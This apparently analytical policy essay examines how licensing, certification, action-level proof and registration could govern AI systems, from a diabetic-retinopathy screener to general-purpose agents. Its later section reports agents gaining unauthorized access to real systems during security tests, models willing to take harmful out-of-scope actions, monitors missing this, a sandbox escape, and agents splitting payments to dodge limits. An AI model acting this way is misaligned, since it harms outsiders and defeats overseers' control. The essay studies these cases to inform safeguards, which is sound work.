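In 2018, the FDA authorized LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, to detect diabetic retinopathy without a physician reading the images. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness, often without early symptoms. A clinic staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either recommends a visit to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, it gives no result.

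The developer tested the system at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of eye imaging and received about four hours of training. The researchers could fully analyze the results of 819 of the 900 participants. Independent experts graded more detailed images of the same eyes and found that 198 of these 819 participants had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of the 198, or 87.4%, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. Both figures were above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

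The trial avoided two weaknesses of Utah's agreement rates. The researchers compared the software with the best available evidence of disease, and they included enough sick patients to measure how many it missed.

Even so, the system is accurate enough only for some tasks. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would find about 87 and miss 13, and it would wrongly flag about 95 of the other 900. More than half of the people it flagged would not have the disease. That is acceptable for screening, because the next step is an eye examination, but it would be unacceptable if the software ordered laser treatment.

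The FDA limited the system's original authorization to adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it required clinics to use a particular camera. The authorization excluded pregnant patients, people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and people who had had certain eye treatments. The system did not screen for glaucoma or other eye diseases. Its developer has accepted liability for its diagnoses, which gives the developer a reason to stay within these limits.

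LumineticsCore did not need a medical license because the FDA authorized it as a device, but this leaves a question for state boards. *Navigating the AI Frontier*, published by the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy, summarizes a talk by Frank Meyers, a lawyer for the Federation of State Medical Boards. Meyers asked who is practicing physical therapy when a nurse oversees an AI application that provides it, since neither the nurse nor the application holds a physical therapy license. The problem is smaller for LumineticsCore, whose result leads to a referral to a specialist, than for software that treats the patient.

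### A law firm that runs on AI

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. At launch, it charged as little as £2 for a polite reminder letter. Many of these debts are far too small to justify what a solicitor would usually charge.

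Garfield needed authorization because England lets anyone give general legal advice but allows only authorized people and firms to conduct litigation or carry out a few other "reserved" activities. The SRA already licensed firms as well as individual solicitors, so it did not need a new kind of permission.

The SRA sought assurances about how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented output. The system may not propose case law, where AI models have often made up citations. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA can impose conditions on the firm, revoke its authorization or close it down, and can seek penalties against the solicitors personally.

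This evidence was much thinner than the evidence for LumineticsCore, but Garfield's software also has less freedom. It needs the client's approval for each step, so it does not act unsupervised in the sense used here. But the client may not know whether the claim is legally sound, so this approval checks what the client wants more than the quality of the work. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check all of the software's output at first and later only a sample, as in Utah's pilots.

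### Software and the unauthorized practice of law

American states generally reserve more legal work for lawyers, and software companies have faced claims of unauthorized practice for decades. In 1999, a federal court in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. The state legislature changed the law within months to exempt software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), another federal appeals court found that a seller of bankruptcy software had practiced law because the program made legal choices for its customers, such as which property to claim as exempt.

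More recent disputes about AI have mostly not reached that question. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". A law firm sued it for unauthorized practice, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission brought a separate case over the advertising because the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a lawyer. In February 2025, the commission finalized an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from making such claims without evidence.

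In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practiced law by helping a woman try to reopen a disability case she had settled, and that this led to a stream of baseless filings. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The complaint is unusual because the alleged victim is the user's opponent. User reviews and disclaimers don't protect such a third party, so this kind of harm fits the argument for licensing that even Milton Friedman accepted.

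### States that ban AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but these bans vary in what they forbid. Nevada's 2025 law mainly forbids companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental healthcare. Illinois's stricter 2025 law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions independently. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with consent, for keeping records. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

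Illinois gives companies no way to earn permission, however good their evidence is. In a promising 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers designed, participants with depression reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, and researchers monitored the conversations so that they could step in. The trial therefore supports a supervised pilot more than unsupervised use.

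Supporters of the bans worry about rare, severe harm, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager. Rent-seeking may also play a part, since the bans protect licensed therapists from a cheap competitor. A ban on products sold as therapy does little for people who confide in a general chatbot, and it could even favor general chatbots over products designed and tested for therapy.

In 2025, Utah chose a milder rule that allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. A company that files a written safety policy with the state and follows it gains a legal defense against some claims. The rule is closer to registration than to licensing, because the state does not test the chatbot first.

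### Is AI advice protected speech?

Therapy and legal advice consist largely of words, and the First Amendment limits states' power to restrict speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. But it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech. Prescribing a drug is fairly clearly conduct, but advice is harder to classify.

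Lower courts have disagreed about people who give advice or information without the required license or procedure. In 2024, one federal appeals court sided with a Texas veterinarian who advised pet owners online without examining their animals. Another upheld North Carolina's surveying license requirement, which a drone operator had challenged because he wanted to sell maps with measurements. In 2025, a third court agreed that New York's licensing rule restricted the speech of volunteers who wanted to give free legal advice about debt lawsuits, but it applied a fairly lenient test because the rule did not depend on the message.

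The Supreme Court gave talk therapy stronger protection in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), ruling 8–1 for a Colorado counselor who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. It held that the law, as applied to her conversations, discriminated by viewpoint. A company could cite the case against an AI therapy ban, but the comparison is imperfect because Colorado restricted what a licensed counselor could say, while Illinois restricts who or what may provide therapy.

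*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court will not decide the question in this case.

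A licensing requirement would therefore be easier to defend in court for an agent that renews prescriptions than for one that only gives advice. States that want to limit AI advice could reduce their legal risk by targeting false claims, as Nevada largely does, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

### Permission for a company and a task

| | Driverless cars in California | LumineticsCore | Garfield.Law | AI therapy in Illinois |
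|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine may do | Drive passengers | Screen for one eye disease | Prepare and pursue debt claims, with the client's approval | Support a therapist |
| Who holds the permission | Manufacturer | Developer | Law firm | Human professionals only |
| How the regulator or law sets its scope | Roads, areas, speeds, hours and conditions | Patients, disease and camera | Small debts and no proposed case law | Mostly administrative tasks |
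| Evidence required | Test miles and a safety case | Trial against expert-graded images | Assurances about the firm's safeguards | No route to approval |
| How permission ends | Restriction, suspension or revocation | Recall or withdrawal | Conditions, revocation or closure | Fines for unauthorized therapy |

None of these regulators asked whether a machine was fit to join an occupation. LumineticsCore could not do most of an ophthalmologist's work. It performs only one task, which is partly why the FDA could authorize it based on a trial of 900 people. A trial covering everything an ophthalmologist does would have been far larger and might never have been completed.

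The evidence behind each approval also varied with the harm an error could do. Regulators approved Garfield without a published trial, but a bad debt letter usually costs only money, and a court can reject a bad claim. A driverless car can kill a stranger who never agreed to ride in it. Like those approvals, Bergman's proposed license for a rural clinic would limit the work by setting, but a system that takes histories and recommends care for any complaint would still have a much broader task than any of the three systems regulators approved.

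The choice of regulator may also matter. Taxi drivers do not run the California DMV, eye doctors do not run the FDA, and the SRA is independent of the solicitors' professional association, but state medical boards lack that independence from doctors.

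## Can a license work for general-purpose agents?

An occupational license poorly suits an agent that can do almost any office task, because the agent's work doesn't match any occupation's scope of practice. Researchers have proposed limiting how independently such agents act, requiring proof before each risky action, and registering the companies behind them. For an action such as a large payment to a stranger, checking the facts of that payment would prevent more harm than testing the agent's general ability.

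### Work that crosses occupations

A general-purpose agent combines a language model with tools for tasks such as reading email and making bank transfers. As *Sapien* (2026) describes it, a control program gives the model the user's request and a record of the steps so far, the model chooses the next tool, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Commercial assistants such as Muse and Gemini Spark work this way, as does the open-source agent OpenClaw.

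A general-purpose agent could fix a company's website, reply to a job applicant, order chairs and draft a contract within an hour. If each kind of work needed its own license, someone would have to decide in the middle of a task which license applied. A single license for all of it would be weak evidence of how well the agent did any one job.

The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter rules on high-risk uses, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is hard to predict what people will use an adaptable agent for. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A provider could therefore avoid the stricter rules by writing an exclusion, even if the agent could still do the excluded work.

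A company can also narrow the agent's job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests this for straightforward work such as processing claims or handling refund disputes. A regulator could license an agent that handles only refunds, much as the FDA authorized software for one eye disease. But the agent would lose the versatility that makes general-purpose agents attractive.

### Five levels of autonomy

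*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what the user does instead of by the type of work.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the user, who can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
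| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision, while the user can only watch and switch it off |

The level is a design choice, so a very capable agent could still run at level 1. It is also separate from the range of things the agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator might run harmlessly at level 5, while one with access to a bank account could do serious damage at level 4.

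Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A government agency, nonprofit or company would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays at or below the stated level, and the certifier would run private tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. Connecting the agent to a new database could invalidate the certificate, though minor changes might get a faster review.

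To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. Otherwise, a helper would begin by approving or rejecting its actions and become more involved in each round until the agent reached that rate. This works well for an agent that stops and waits for approval, but less well for one that acts alone and does the job badly, because that agent would miss the success rate without being any less independent. Testers would need to examine what it did without asking for approval.

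Reading an agent's code is a cheaper way to assess it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues had three researchers score the code of ten applications built on AutoGen, a framework for making agents. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning their agents never consulted the user. The researchers' scores agreed fairly well overall, at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But agreement was only 0.30 on what actions the software could take, which is crucial for judging how much damage it could do.

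Even an accurate certificate would not prevent approval fatigue at level 4. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may not recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

### Proof before each irreversible action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how institutions control people with dangerous powers. For example, separate authorities confirm facts such as a physician's registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, rather than inspecting the physician's reasoning before every prescription for a controlled drug.

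The proposal applies this to software. The agent can plan however it likes but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions by itself:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A control hub gives it a random identifier and a list of the proofs it needs.
2. The agent collects each proof from an independent source. The source adds a cryptographic signature that covers the facts, the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot alter the proof or reuse it for another action.
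3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the action if any proof is missing or out of date.
4. If the action passes, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

An agent that wants to release new software might need proof that the code passed its tests, that two reviewers approved it, and that a scan found no serious security flaws. Permission would depend on this proof rather than on the agent's ability or occupation, which makes the rule a good match for general-purpose agents.

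Someone still has to decide which actions need proof and write sensible rules for them. The hub can confirm who signed a proof but not whether its contents are true, and anyone who stole a source's signing key could forge one. An agent might also split a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration but has not measured how much harm the method prevents.

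### Permission that can shrink or grow

Circumstances can change after someone authorizes an action but before it happens. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) addresses this by asking whether the evidence behind a permission is still valid and still applies.

Suppose a trading agent performed well in tests under normal market conditions, and then the market crashes. The test results are no longer good evidence that the agent can trade safely. The authorization system could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. The agent's authority could expand again later, but never beyond a ceiling set by whoever delegated the work.

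The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. An order might be approved under version 41 and wait in a queue. If new evidence lowers the trading limit before the order goes out, the version becomes 42, and the gateway rejects the order until the agent gets new approval. A nurse's license in Texas can run for two years between renewals, but this kind of permission could change within seconds.

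Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading. The design also depends on the system detecting that conditions have changed, because a gateway that did not detect the crash would keep accepting the orders.

In the skill-by-skill design by Weber and Taneja, an agent first only observes, then drafts work in isolation, then submits work for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, the low and falling correction rate that it needs for promotion has a precise definition. The rate ρ must be at or below a set limit τ and lower than it was three batches earlier:

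ρₜ ≤ τ and ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃

Taken literally, the second condition would block an agent that never needed correction, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. A regulator could waive that condition once the rate was low enough.

Rare tasks are a harder problem. If each batch contained 50 cases, a first promotion under this formula would take at least four batches, or 200 cases. A company that added 40 new suppliers a year would need five years to reach that number. Pooling results from many companies would be faster, but suppliers and fraud risks differ between companies.

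### Registering agents

Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* describes the problem as one of identifying which AI caused the harm.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary register with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration offers legal protections in return for more information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists this information as the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. Full registration adds a bond and a dispute-resolution agreement that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents.

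Blycha and colleagues point out that this system responds only after an agent has acted outside its registered function. Their own design would check each significant action against the agent's recorded authority before the agent takes it. They also want organizations to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Without such pressure, the most careless companies would have the least reason to join a voluntary register.

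A bank would also need a way to confirm that an agent's credentials were genuine. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests copying the certificates that web browsers use to verify websites, but the infrastructure for agents does not exist yet. A proposal in the newsletter AI Frontiers would let each party decide how much to check based on the risk. In Congress, the AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify technical standards for authenticating agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

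### Paying a new supplier $40,000

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent receives a $40,000 invoice for machine parts from a company it has never paid, and a manager tells it to pay. The invoice could be genuine, or a fraudster could have replaced the supplier's bank details.

A license for purchasing agents might require tests with fake invoices, insurance for the operator, and a limit of $50,000 per payment. The limit would not stop a fraudulent payment below $50,000, so the agent would have to spot the fraud itself.

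A level 4 certificate would mean that the certifier had tested whether the agent asks for approval before making a consequential payment. It would not set a dollar limit or include any information about the supplier. When the agent asks, the manager, who has already requested the payment, may look at the same fake invoice and approve it.

Under an action-level rule, the agent would not hold the bank password. Before releasing the money, the hub might require a purchase order, a warehouse delivery record, the bank's confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier, and approval from someone who did not choose the supplier.

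| Problem | License | Level 4 certificate | Action-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster changed the bank account | Caught only if the agent notices | Caught only if the agent or manager notices | Bank confirmation fails |
| Nobody ordered the parts | Caught only if the agent notices | Caught only if the agent or manager notices | No purchase order |
| A genuine supplier overcharges | Caught only if the agent notices | Caught only if the agent or manager notices | Missed unless the rule covers prices |
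| The operator cannot repay a loss | Insurance may cover it | Not addressed | Not addressed |

An agent could also get around the action-level rule. If the rule applied only to payments above $10,000, the agent could pay the supplier in five installments of $8,000. The company could prevent this by adding up payments to each supplier, or by requiring proof before the first payment to any new account.

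If the finance department lowered the agent's limit to $25,000 while the payment was in a queue, proofs collected that morning might not have expired. The security group OWASP has warned about purchasing agents that keep using an old authorization after someone cuts the spending limit. Shajari's version numbers would stop such a payment if the system had recorded the new limit.

Extra checks are not worthwhile for every purchase. Suppose 1 in 200 invoices from new suppliers is fraudulent and the agent catches 95% of those. The expected loss on a $40,000 invoice is then $10 (0.005 × 0.05 × $40,000), so a check that would catch the remaining fraud is worth up to $10 on that invoice, but only up to one cent on a $40 order for printer paper.

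### Limits written in words and limits built into systems

Several incidents in 2026 show why it matters whether software enforces an agent's limits. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

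The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. In 10 of 122 runs of one security test, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not explicitly told them which actions were prohibited. In both sets of tests, the models ran without some of their usual safeguards.

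These cases therefore do not show agents breaking an explicit rule about scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggests that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped. But Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, regardless of how the models interpreted those environments.

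Anthropic later ran a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after noting that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in real work. Still, a company would be unwise to protect its bank account with only a written limit.

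The incidents also support Salfeld-Nebgen's preference for outside evidence. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A signed statement from a bank, by contrast, does not depend on the agent's account of its actions.

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software architecture can address some concerns about agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. That seems right for limits that a computer can check, such as the size of a payment. But access controls can fail. A failed control caused Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A regulator that relied on such controls would need to test them as carefully as it tests the agent.

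### What remains of licensing

Staged authority carries over well if it applies to actions instead of an occupation. A purchasing agent could start by preparing payments, then pay familiar suppliers on its own, and later pay new ones up to a limit. The company could expand one permission without expanding the others.

A named person or company must also remain responsible for the agent. Kolt (2026) warns that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. These tools can still influence the companies and people in charge. Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the company Norm Ai go further, proposing to test a new kind of legal entity for agents, the AIC, in a regulatory sandbox (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

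A new legal entity would still need a responsible person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. A supplier seeking payment would have little recourse against an entity with no such person and no money.

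A general-purpose agent's license can still be revoked, but revocation has to cancel every permission the agent has already received or passed on. Suspending a purchasing agent's license would achieve little if its bank password still worked, or if it had given another agent permission to pay. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating authority to agents.

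A broad entry examination would not work for general-purpose agents, because no test could cover every job they might do. Relying on professional judgment would not work either. Shajari points out that an employee may decline to do something permitted because it seems inappropriate, but an organization cannot assume that an agent will do the same. Companies can turn some of this judgment into rules, such as requiring a second person's approval, but it is much harder to write a rule for noticing that a deal seems suspicious.

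Occupational licenses can still control particular actions. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, proof of a valid registration is one of the conditions for issuing a controlled drug. Similarly, a general-purpose agent could order chairs without a license but need a clinical license before a pharmacy accepted its prescription.

The government has little reason to require a license for agents that make ordinary purchases. The company that deploys the agent usually bears most of the loss from a bad payment, and its bank and insurer can insist on checks. The case for government rules is stronger when an agent can harm outsiders, as the models in the security tests did.
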